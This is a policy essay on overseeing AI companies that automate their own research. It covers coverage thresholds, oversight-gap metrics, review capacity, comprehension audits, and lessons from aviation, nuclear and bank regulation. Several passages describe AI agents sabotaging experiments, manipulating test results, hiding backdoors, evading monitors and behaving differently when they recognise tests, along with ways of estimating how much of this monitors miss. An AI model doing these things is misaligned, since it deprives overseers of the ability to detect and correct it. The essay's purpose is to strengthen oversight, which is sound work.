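Legislators can join the conditions of a combined trigger with "and" or with "or". SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for developers that meet both the computing and revenue conditions, so a company can avoid those duties by staying below either threshold. With "or", it would have to stay below both, but the law would again cover the supermarket chains.

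A better combination would use size to decide who must report and activity to decide who faces stricter rules. SB 27's two conditions would work reasonably well for the reporting duty, because they would probably cover the hypothetical company while exempting most of the start-ups that Sacks worries about. Once officials learned from the company's reports that AI was running most of the experiments, they could apply the stricter rules for that activity.

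Somebody would still have to keep the numbers up to date. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators replaced this power with annual advice from the Department of Technology, so changing the definition requires a new law. SB 27 would give officials more freedom by having the state's emergency services office adjust the bill's computing caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses the bill but writes that a year earlier he would have been too worried about officials implementing it poorly or too aggressively.

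Officials could also designate companies or models case by case. The European Commission can already designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations if its capabilities or impact match those of models above that threshold, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model should not be classed with those models. Case-by-case designation is the best way to deal with an unusually efficient model that no formula covers. But officials can't designate a model they have never heard of, so they would still need a formula to determine which companies must report.

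Another weakness of designation is that companies can challenge it in court. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress let a council of regulators designate companies other than banks whose failure could endanger the financial system. The council designated four. One of them, the insurer MetLife, sued, and in 2016 a judge overturned its designation, partly because the council hadn't considered the cost to the company. By the end of 2018, none of the four was still designated. MetLife's case took more than a year. An AI company could train several new models in that time, so its designation would need to stay in force while it appealed.

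## What an overseer would need to know

Once a law covers a company, officials have to decide what to ask it. If they ask for everything, a company running thousands of AI agents could send them more logs than they can read. It would be more useful to ask how much of the agents' work needs checking, and how much of it anyone checks.

### The three parts of the oversight gap

The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the research needs (oversight demand) and how much it gets (oversight achieved). Chan and colleagues add a third quantity, oversight capacity, which is how much oversight the company could provide given its staff's expertise, time and monitoring tools.

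A company can't achieve more than its capacity allows, but it may achieve less. For example, it may have excellent reviewers but move them to other work before a launch.

AI can raise capacity by taking over routine coding, which leaves researchers more time for checking. A company can also watch its agents continuously, which human staff would not tolerate. But if AI lets the company employ fewer researchers, fewer people will be able to review the work, and those who remain may understand less of it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI were worse at understanding the concepts, reading the code and fixing faults than those who did not.

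Demand can also fall if AI makes fewer mistakes than people do, or rise if there is more work to check or the stakes are higher. A decision to train the next model matters more when each model is a bigger advance over the last. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* points out that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions. Even if AI researchers were more careful than human ones, that much extra work would probably overwhelm the people checking it.

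### When reviewers fall behind

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 changes a week to its code, data and training methods. Staff have 200 hours a week for review, and each review takes 15 minutes. They can check 800 changes, or 8 percent. If the agents double their output and nothing else changes, staff can check only 4 percent.

Those figures describe capacity. If staff spend 80 of the 200 hours meeting a deadline, they check only 480 changes, yet the company can still truthfully report that it sets aside 200 hours a week for review.

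Reviewers who pick changes at random spend most of their time on ones that could do little harm. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 changes contain a serious flaw, and reviewers spot every flaw in the changes they look at. The company sorts the changes by risk, and its high-risk group of 500 includes 40 of the 50 flawed changes. If output doubles, all these numbers double, but the reviewers' hours stay the same.

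| Changes per week | Serious flaws | Caught by random review | Caught by reviewing high-risk changes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | About 4 | About 40 |
| 20,000 | 100 | About 4 | About 64 |

Sorting by risk lets the same staff catch ten times as many flaws, but volume is still a problem. When output doubles, the number of flaws they miss rises from about 10 to 36.

Doubling the output also makes sorting mistakes harder to discover. Before the doubling, the 500 high-risk reviews take 125 hours a week, which leaves time to check 300 routine changes at random. Those checks have a 27 percent chance each week of finding at least one of the ten flaws that the company wrongly treated as routine, and a 96 percent chance over ten weeks. After the doubling, the high-risk reviews would take 250 hours, so nobody would check the routine changes, and the company could keep misclassifying dangerous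 changes without noticing.

An overseer needs to know how many changes fall into each risk group and how many of those a person checks. An overall review rate of 8 percent could mean that people check most of the high-risk changes or almost none of them.

### Fourteen measures for six questions

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for automated research that together address six questions. They also rate how sensitive each metric is, and the last column below roughly follows those ratings.

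| Question | Metrics | Who holds the data | How they can mislead | Publish or report confidentially |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much research does AI do? | Researchers' use of time; headcount and performance; computing power by use; computing's share of research spending | The company, though outsiders can estimate some of it | Other causes, such as chip prices, change the figures | Mostly confidential |
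| How fast is capability growing? | Scores on research tests; computing power needed to reach a given score | The company and outside testers | Tests are tidier than real research | Publish |
| Is safety work keeping pace? | Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams; staff surveys | The company, or researchers working with it | People misjudge their own speed, and safety is hard to score | Publish |
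| Who approves high-stakes decisions? | Surveys of AI's part in each decision | The company | Staff may play down AI's role | Confidential |
| What may AI do without asking? | Permission lists | The company | Practice may be looser than the rules | Publish a summary only |
| How often do people find errors or subversion late? | Planted sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; reviews of defects; counts of real incidents | Mostly the company | Nobody can count what nobody noticed | Publish test results, report incidents confidentially |

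No single metric is reliable enough to use alone. For example, an overseer should worry more about AI taking part in more high-stakes decisions if defects in its work are also rising.

### How much AI does and how fast it improves

Companies have begun to publish some of these figures. *Claude Already "Leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D Work*, a Chinese news report by Yang, gives Anthropic's own numbers for August 2026. About 30,000 agents were working at the same time, and Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. But Claude was not fully autonomous in any kind of work that Anthropic measured. Ginns and colleagues report that agent workdays per researcher at OpenAI rose elevenfold in five months.

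Officials would need figures like these often. If Anthropic's share rose steadily, it gained about four percentage points a month, so a three-month-old figure would be about 12 points too low.

Computing's share of research spending is easy to calculate, because accountants already record both numbers, but it can be misread. Some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 of computing power a day on coding agents, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). At that rate, a researcher would use $5.75 million of computing power over 250 working days. If the researcher costs $1 million a year to employ, computing makes up 85 percent of the total. If the price of computing halved, the share would fall to 74 percent, even if the agents did the same amount of work.

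Headcount can also mislead an overseer, because it may not fall as AI takes over more of the research. As long as one essential part of the work needs people, AI makes those people more valuable, and the company may keep hiring until shortly before it automates everything.

An overseer can miss how close a company is to a sudden acceleration when people still do one step of the research. Suppose a project has ten steps that take people equally long. If AI does nine of them 100 times as fast and people still do the tenth, the project finishes about nine times as fast as it would with people doing every step. If AI then takes over the tenth step at the same speed, its share of the steps rises only from 90 to 100 percent, but the project finishes 100 times as fast as it would with people alone.

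Test scores give more warning, because a company can run tests before it hands the work to AI. But an average score hides large differences between kinds of task. Udinmwen reports OpenAI figures in which agents finished, without help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well on 79 percent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model). A company might therefore let agents look after its training runs long before it trusted them with its core software, even though training runs are what an overseer most wants people to watch.

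Testers can also measure how much less computing power a company needs each year to reach the same score. If the company needs half as much as last year, its efficiency has doubled. This measures progress directly, but it doesn't show whether AI or people made the improvement, or how good the best model has become.

Output figures are the easiest to overinterpret. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced in September that the company had achieved its goal of an automated research intern, able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but warned that overall progress probably wouldn't speed up as much.

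### Whether safety work keeps pace

An overseer also needs to know whether AI is helping safety researchers as much as it helps the people making models more capable. According to Yang, safety accounted for about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic spent on research during one week in July, and about 12 percent of the computing power spent on AI-driven research. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that safety teams are not slower than others to hand work to AI. But the figures cover a single week, and the company decides what counts as safety. They also measure only the computing power used, so they don't show whether the safety work succeeded.

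Staff surveys are an easy way to compare teams. A company can ask its safety researchers and its pretraining researchers how much faster AI makes them, and see whether one group is speeding up more than the other. Estimating the company's overall progress from the answers is much harder. Anthropic thought that AI would have to raise staff productivity by about ten times the fourfold gain it had observed before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research guessed that speeding up people's work about fivefold would be enough. The same survey result could therefore be alarming or unremarkable, depending on which estimate is used. Comparing two teams avoids most of this dispute, provided neither team is much more enthusiastic about AI than the other.

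Controlled trials would give better evidence. People alone, AI alone and mixed teams would attempt the same tasks, some from safety research and some from capabilities research. If people in the mixed teams mostly checked the AI's work, and those teams did better than AI alone, that would show the checking still improved the results. If AI alone did just as well, the company would be tempted to drop the checking. These trials are expensive because they take up skilled researchers' time.

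Even a good trial may overstate progress on safety. It is easy to check whether a program runs faster, but a safety method may seem to work because the model has learned to hide its misbehaviour.

### Decisions and permissions

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy its systems. That may well be true, but a manager making the final decision might have seen only options that AI proposed, in a memo that AI drafted.

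Chan and colleagues suggest a short survey on AI's role in each high-stakes decision a company makes, such as launching a training run or dividing computing power between teams. The people responsible for the decision would record whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the documents or made a recommendation that they adopted almost unchanged. They would also record how they checked its work. Companies could add these questions to the forms staff already complete to approve a training run.

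Staff might play down AI's role to protect their reputations, so an inspector should compare some of their answers with the drafts and logs. The answers would also reveal a company's strategy, which is a good reason to send them to a regulator in confidence.

A permission list sets out what AI systems may do and how much human approval each action needs. It might cover changing the code in use, starting a training run or opening sensitive data. A company has to make these choices before it can use agents, so writing them down takes little extra work. The list can also give an overseer early warning that, for example, agents will soon be allowed to start large training runs without approval. The overseer can then ask questions before the first run begins.

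But managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them, so an overseer needs the list, a record of exceptions and some of the logs. A company could safely publish a general rule, such as that no AI system may change production code by itself, but the full list might show an attacker which systems are easiest to misuse.

### Errors that people find late

Reviewers need to find flaws before anyone uses the work, because a flaw found months later may already have affected another model. Chan and colleagues propose that companies take random samples of AI's work and record its defects, whether a person had reviewed it, and when someone found each defect. If people keep reviewing the same share of the work but find a larger share of the defects after the work is in use, the oversight gap is probably widening. This method works best for code, because experts can reasonably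 disagree about whether an analysis of an experiment is defective.

Companies would separately record attempts by AI to subvert their research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, manipulating test results or hiding a backdoor in the code. Each record would describe how the company detected the attempt and whether the AI seemed to be pursuing a goal or to have misunderstood its instructions.

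According to Yang, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and the company's monitoring blocked about one in 47,000. That comes to at least 21,000 blocked decisions. Some of these may have been harmless, and the figure doesn't show how many harmful ones the monitoring missed.

A company can estimate what it misses by planting sabotage. Staff instruct a model to sabotage work in a protected copy of the company's systems and see how often the monitoring catches it. Suppose the monitoring catches 80 percent of the planted attempts and, in the same month, 80 real ones. A simple estimate of the real total is

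80 / 0.8 = 100,

so about 20 got through. The true number could be much higher if a model acting on its own hides better than one following orders.

The detection rate also helps an overseer interpret a rising count of detected attempts. A company that improves its monitoring will catch more attempts even if its models behave no worse. Without the detection rate, officials might punish the company with the most thorough monitoring.

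Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as scheming or cheating on a task, give some warning before a model starts real work. But models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them, so a good result is weaker evidence than it looks.

### What to publish and what to report confidentially

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting. They consider four metrics the most promising: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, how computing power is divided among uses, and the share of research spending that goes to computing. They suggest that governments might collect only industry-wide totals. This would protect each company's secrets, but it could hide which company most needs attention. If four developers each had 2 incidents and a fifth had 42, the average would be 10. The regulator should therefore see each company's figures, even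 if the public sees only the total.

Publication lets many more people look for mistakes. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covered several of the same subjects as the 14 metrics, including how researchers spend their time, what they think of AI, and how the company's use of agents compares with its labour costs. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants companies to publish information about trends and risks in automated research. It also wants Congress to legislate for incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and transparency about how companies manage those risks.

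A law would matter most when a company's figures became embarrassing, because a company that publishes voluntarily can stop, or change its definitions so that nobody can compare one year with the next. It may also understate how much AI does, for fear of government intervention. Standard definitions and outside checks would make it harder to change the definitions or understate AI's role.

Some redaction is reasonable, but readers need to know what is missing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. A law could require this disclosure in every public report and give the regulator the unredacted version.

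### Questioning the people responsible

None of these metrics measures whether staff understand what AI has built. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

Their comprehension audits would test that understanding by questioning the people behind a contribution, such as a new dataset or an experiment and its conclusions. The people who directed the work and accepted the results would have to answer for it, even if hundreds of agents did most of it. The company would propose who attends, but the auditors would check the names against the project's history and could summon others.

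How much the staff must understand between them depends on the part of the work.

| Tier | What it covers | What the staff must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the code behaves, and the decisions made along the way | A thorough grasp, including the reasons for important choices |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results | Good knowledge and proper care |
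| Limited | The inner workings of the model and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field as a whole understands |

The auditors prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. The meeting might last up to 90 minutes, and staff may use AI only to find and display files. The auditors look for evidence that the staff understood what they were approving. They should not let a failure count against anyone in a performance review, which should encourage people to admit what they don't know.

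A serious gap in an important part of the work counts as a failure, which leads to a pause in development and release. For recursive self-improvement, the most important consequence is that the pause also covers internal use. If a company's staff couldn't explain a change to its training method, the company couldn't use the resulting model for research on the next model.

A company with a gap in a less important part receives a conditional pass and a deadline to fix it. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the company faces the same restrictions as after a failure until the meeting is held. An appeal doesn't suspend these restrictions. Repeated failures can force the company to withdraw existing releases.

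Auditors need to question only a small sample to detect a widespread loss of understanding. If a tenth of all contributions would fail and the auditors choose 20 at random, their chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88,

or 88 percent. If only one in twenty would fail, the chance falls to 64 percent. Twenty passes in a row are also less reassuring than they sound, because that could easily happen at a company where a tenth of the work would fail. Random sampling would rarely find a single disastrous change among thousands. The auditors would therefore choose some contributions at random and others because they seemed risky.

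In a study of open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, Bodkin and colleagues found signs that human attention to code review is declining. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell by 64 percent where the code's authors had visibly used AI, and by 54 percent elsewhere. The second figure suggests that AI authorship may not be the whole explanation, although some people use AI without leaving a trace. These numbers are a good reason to test understanding inside frontier developers, but they don't show that it has collapsed there, since those companies may review their work differently.

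Comprehension audits are untested. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot at a frontier developer, in which two full-time auditors would carry out at least 22 audits. They estimate it would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the time to introduce the auditors to its systems. The auditors would first grade each audit separately, with a target of agreeing at least 90 percent of the time. If they found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the questions were too easy.

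For the company, 150 hours is less than four weeks of one person's time, so the pilot is worth trying. But even a reliable audit would test only whether people understood a change, and a team could answer every question correctly about a method that produced a dangerous model.

### Who receives the information

A good report is of little use if the company's managers can withhold it. Under the White House accord, outside auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. If the directors wanted to protect a launch, they could delay acting on a bad finding, and public officials might never hear of it.

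Ginns and colleagues' proposal for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, would send the results of outside monitoring to an independent review panel instead of the developer. The panel would report to a government body and could bypass the company's board to do so. It could also check what managers told it against a copy of the AI's records held outside the company.

This arrangement is much better than relying on the board, but it needs a new government body to receive the reports. As with auditors, the company must not be able to choose or dismiss the panel's members.

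### The minimum an overseer needs

A regulator doesn't need all 14 metrics on its first day. To judge whether people still control a company's research, it needs at least:

1. A list of every model the company uses internally, including unreleased ones, with the date each began research work.
2. What each model may do without approval, and any exceptions.
3. The name of the person who approved each high-stakes decision, and what AI contributed to it.
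4. The number of changes AI makes in each risk group, and the share that people check.
5. Serious errors and attempts at subversion, with how and when the company found them, reported within days.
6. How the company divides its computing power, including the share for safety.
7. Access to the original logs, and the right to question staff about work the overseer chooses.

The first six come from the company, so they are only as reliable as the checks that the seventh allows.

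Even with all of this information, an overseer could not know how much subversion had gone undetected, or whether a model that behaved well in tests would still do so when it could cause real damage. Most of the 14 metrics measure automation that has already happened, and none can reliably predict when AI will take over the last task that still slows research down. No existing measure shows how large an oversight gap is too dangerous to allow, so somebody would have to set a limit without knowing whether it was low enough.

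## Whether a regulator can know enough

To decide how large an oversight gap is too dangerous, a regulator needs expertise, access and standing as well as a company's figures. Its staff must be able to understand what they see. It must be able to get the facts, which a company may withhold or give to the wrong official. And it must have the legal power and political backing to contradict a company and be obeyed. People who complain that officials don't understand AI usually mean that the officials lack expertise, but better engineers won't help an agency that never sees a company's unreleased models or whose findings everybody can ignore.

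### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency Amodei wants to copy for AI, lets some of a manufacturer's employees do much of the checking of a new aircraft on its behalf, because manufacturers have far more engineers. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 45 FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people.

The MAX had a new flight-control program called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots asking. In 2016 Boeing made it much more powerful, allowing it to move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and to do so at low speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents describing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it anyway, but key certification engineers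 and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. In both of the MAX's fatal crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

A panel of experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA concluded in 2019 that FAA staff knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. A US House committee found that Boeing had also withheld the result of a 2012 simulator test, in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

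The FAA also sometimes responded weakly to risks its own staff had identified. According to the House committee, its managers overruled specialists who wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months later.

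A regulator can safely delegate checks only if it keeps enough experts to decide which checks matter, and if the company must tell those experts whenever it changes something they relied on. AI regulators should adopt both conditions, but the disclosure requirement would help them less. FAA engineers could have understood MCAS if Boeing had explained it, because they could calculate what moving the tail by 2.5 degrees would do. An AI company might fully and honestly report a change to its training method without anyone, including its own researchers, being able to predict the effect.

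### Inspectors at every nuclear plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) solves much of the access problem by stationing inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, normally at least two per site. The inspectors have offices there, can go almost anywhere and can read the plant's records. The NRC usually moves them within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

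Amodei's plan for evaluators inside AI companies raises the same worry. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo expects auditors who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks on Fridays to find it hard to criticise the friends they make there. Rotating auditors regularly would help, but a regulator with very few experts would struggle to replace them.

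Inspectors on site can still miss a serious problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick was holding back the cooling water. The acid had been leaking for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission task force concluded that the agency had failed to put together information it already had.

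NRC staff were worried about this type of leak at similar plants, and in late 2001 they drafted an order to close Davis-Besse by the end of the year for an inspection. The agency instead let the plant run until mid-February. Its inspector general found that it did so in large part to spare the owner money, a conclusion the NRC's chairman disputed. The inspector general also found that the agency seemed to want "absolute proof" of a safety problem before it would shut down a plant.

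The lesson for AI is to put inspectors where the work happens and have specialists elsewhere combine their reports. But a nuclear inspector can compare a plant with written limits, such as a maximum rate of leakage, and the plant looks much the same from one month to the next. An inspector who walked around an AI company would mostly see people at desks, because the research happens in software. Two inspectors who each read one agent action every ten seconds for 40 hours a week would read 28,800 actions a week. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once in August, so in a week the inspectors could not read even one action per agent.

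### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its investments and its customers rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve's supervisors had access to the bank and had already found many of its weaknesses. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

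Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review the following month. He concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was, and had not made the bank fix the problems they did find quickly enough. In the summer of 2022 they judged that the bank was badly managed and began preparing a formal agreement that would require it to improve, but they still hadn't delivered it when the bank collapsed. Staff told Barr's reviewers that the Federal Reserve had pressed them in earlier years to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting.

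The bank failed far faster than that process moved. On 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of the bank's deposits, and they were trying to withdraw another $100 billion the next day.

Regulators should therefore decide in advance what happens when a company leaves a problem unfixed. For instance, an AI company that missed a deadline to repair its monitoring might automatically lose permission to start new training runs. AI regulators would have less room for error than bank supervisors. The government limited the damage from its late response by guaranteeing every deposit and arranging for another bank to buy most of the business, but it would have no equivalent way to undo the escape of an AI system. Bank supervisors also have agreed measures of danger, such as how much capital a bank holds, whereas there is no agreed way to measure control over automated research.

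Bank regulators themselves have not worked out how to handle advanced AI. American regulators give banks detailed guidance on managing the risks of mathematical models, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that the 2026 revision excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

Ginns and colleagues argue that oversight of aviation, nuclear power and finance has always assumed that people can understand the work, that they can keep up with it, and that somebody is accountable for it. They think recursive self-improvement undermines all three assumptions. Accountability is the easiest to restore, since a law can make a named executive responsible whatever the AI did. But an executive who couldn't follow the research would be accepting responsibility for results they had little ability to predict.

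### The expertise each kind of rule demands

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that choosing a simpler rule would not easily avoid the problem. They find that disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing all require technical and institutional capacity that the American government may not have. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to measure qualities such as safety, so officials have no settled standard to adopt.

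Even disclosure, which seems the least demanding form of oversight because the company does the writing, requires officials to know what to ask for and recognise when an answer leaves something out. The public can't do all of this for them because, as Brundage and colleagues note, many of the important details are confidential and take expert judgement to interpret.

Under a registration rule, officials keep a list of models, so they need to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. This is hard when a company retrains its models every week.

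Licensing requires officials to know the most, because they must judge whether work is safe before it begins. With auditing, private experts do most of the technical work, but officials still have to decide who is qualified to audit and notice when an audit is bad.

Guha and colleagues still see a role for government. They want lawmakers to match each rule to a specific harm and to favour measures that would teach officials more about the risks, such as reporting of harmful incidents.

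Their argument is a strong reason to doubt that a new agency could license automated research competently in its first year. It is a weaker reason to wait until officials are experts, because an agency acquires much of its expertise by doing the work. How much expertise it needs also depends on who has the burden of proof. Officials who must prove that a project is dangerous need to understand it nearly as well as the company does, but if the company must prove that it is safe, they only need to find a serious gap in the company's argument, much as an examiner can fail a thesis without being able to write a better one. Putting the burden on the company does mean that cautious officials will sometimes stop safe work.

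### What governments have now

The Department of Commerce, where Congress may put a new AI regulator, already has a testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI).

The center has some expertise. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, reports that people widely credit it with some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work on models at OpenAI. Leading companies also voluntarily let it test models before release. But it lacks standing, because neither the companies nor the rest of the government has any legal duty to listen to it. It seems to have tested Anthropic's Fable days before the government restricted the model, but according to Transformer its findings had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle between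 presidential advisers and business leaders.

The center's position has since weakened. In April, the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of the center's parent institute is now also the center's acting director. In June, the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter to two White House officials about reports of the order. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would answer to the same two White House officials.

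According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), critics fear the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry, while others think working closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, since presidential advisers may be more likely to read the center's reports even if the public is less likely to see any that embarrass the president.

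The center's regular budget is $10 million a year. Anthropic spent about that much on computing and infrastructure every two hours in the third quarter of 2026. The administration has asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, along with 34 new AI posts, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). IFP estimates that the center needs at least $84 million a year to do the work the administration has already assigned to it, which doesn't include running a licensing system.

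Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger. One of its teams tests how well AI can do AI research, according to its August job advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documents on recent models list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that the American center found. But the institute can't order a company to do anything. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as proceeding carefully as calls for regulation grow. Companies may be letting the institute in partly because it can't punish them, so Parliament would have to add a legal right of access to any new powers it gave the institute.

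The European Union's AI Office has legal powers that the other two lack. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine developers that break the rules. It can also have a model withdrawn from the European market. But its staff have to cover much more than frontier safety, and its powers mostly don't extend to developers' internal use of their models.

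| | US center (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's in July; none of its six teams was hiring at the end of September | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 in all, as of 2025 |
| Money | $10 million a year, or about $15 million in 2026 with a loan | About eight times the US center's $10 million; another £120 million announced in October | Part of the European Commission's budget |
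| Pay | Up to about $195,000 on the normal federal scale, with exceptions for a few senior experts | £65,000 to £145,000, plus a generous pension | EU civil service scales |
| Powers over developers | None | None | Documents, tests, fines and withdrawal from the market |
| Sources | ABC News; Transformer; NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*; IFP | AI Security Institute; ABC News; Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* | European Commission; AI Act |

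### Too few auditors

Governments could rely on private auditors instead, but those are scarce too. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the right skills to staff a demanding system of audits, and that training more may take longer than many people realise. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of those skills, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one".

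A bill in the Massachusetts legislature would test whether there are enough auditors. It would require companies to have a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety practices, and an independent evaluation of their models' catastrophic risks about every four months. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs standards for AI audits, calls continuous auditing "a really intensive ask" but does not think the obstacles are insurmountable.

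More thorough audits would make the shortage more serious. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half people eleven weeks. If each Massachusetts evaluation took the same effort, three a year at each of five developers would keep about nine people busy. But METR was answering a fairly narrow question. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because auditors can't audit a role they don't understand. If a developer has 20 such roles, five full teams would need 100 experts, a large share of the few hundred people who now do this work full time. Many of those people already have jobs at METR or in government.

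Lawmakers can deal with some of this by phasing in the requirement. Representative Sara Jacobs told Irwin that the bill she was working on would have the government do part of the checking until there were enough private auditors. A law with a fixed start date could attract firms that can produce a report but can't assess a frontier developer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

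More auditors would not settle every question, because nobody knows how to establish some of the facts. In August, the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that AI models behave slightly differently depending on whom they think they are talking to, and are more cautious with people who seem to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field does not really know how to solve this. A regulator that hired the world's best experts would have the same difficulty.

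### Better pay and borrowed staff

The obvious way for a regulator to get more expertise is to offer higher salaries. Britain's institute adds a "technical allowance" to normal civil service salaries, which nearly doubles the pay of its most senior staff. In the United States, IFP recommends using existing exceptions to pay senior researchers above the federal cap. There is a precedent in bank regulators, which Congress has long allowed to set their own pay scales. Frontier developers can still offer several times as much, plus shares, so a regulator will mostly attract people who want to do public service. It could attract more of them by relaxing other rules, such as the American center's requirement that staff be US citizens. The British institute may hire people of any nationality.

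The people best qualified to regulate AI companies have often worked for them and may still own their shares. American officials generally can't work on matters that affect their own investments, so they have to sell the shares or stand aside. With only five leading developers, an expert who stands aside from one can't do about a fifth of the work. Experts may also lose the job because of which company they worked for. Transformer reports that people attributed Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

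Officials who hope to join a company later may go easy on it. However, when Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed the careers of 336 lawyers who brought cases for the Securities and Exchange Commission, they found that those who later left for private law firms had generally been tougher, perhaps to show off their skills. But those lawyers could choose among many firms, while an AI specialist has only a few possible employers and so has more to lose by offending one. A ban on working for a regulated company for a year or two after leaving the regulator would reduce the temptation, though it would also put off some recruits.

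In a secondment, a regulator borrows an expert whose old job stays open. This is quick, but IFP suggests it only as a stopgap for the American center. The main federal scheme covers staff from universities, non-profits and other public bodies, so METR could lend someone but Anthropic could not. That rule excludes many people with recent experience of frontier research, but it also avoids the worst conflict of interest, because a researcher on loan from Anthropic would be judging either the company she was about to return to or its rivals.

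### The regulator's own research

The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that nuclear inspectors would understand the technology only if their agency also developed it. Likewise, a regulator that does its own AI research can better judge whether a company's explanation makes sense, and good researchers are more willing to join it. Britain's AI Security Institute offers recruits time for research and chances to publish.

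Such research costs a lot. A model's score depends on how much computing power the testers allow it, so the institute has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). IFP sets aside only a small part of its $84 million for computing, equal to 8 percent of what the center would spend on staff and overheads, or somewhat less than $6 million a year. That is about as much as one of OpenAI's heaviest users of coding agents uses. It might be enough to test for dangerous knowledge of chemistry, but it looks far too little to test whether AI can run a research programme.

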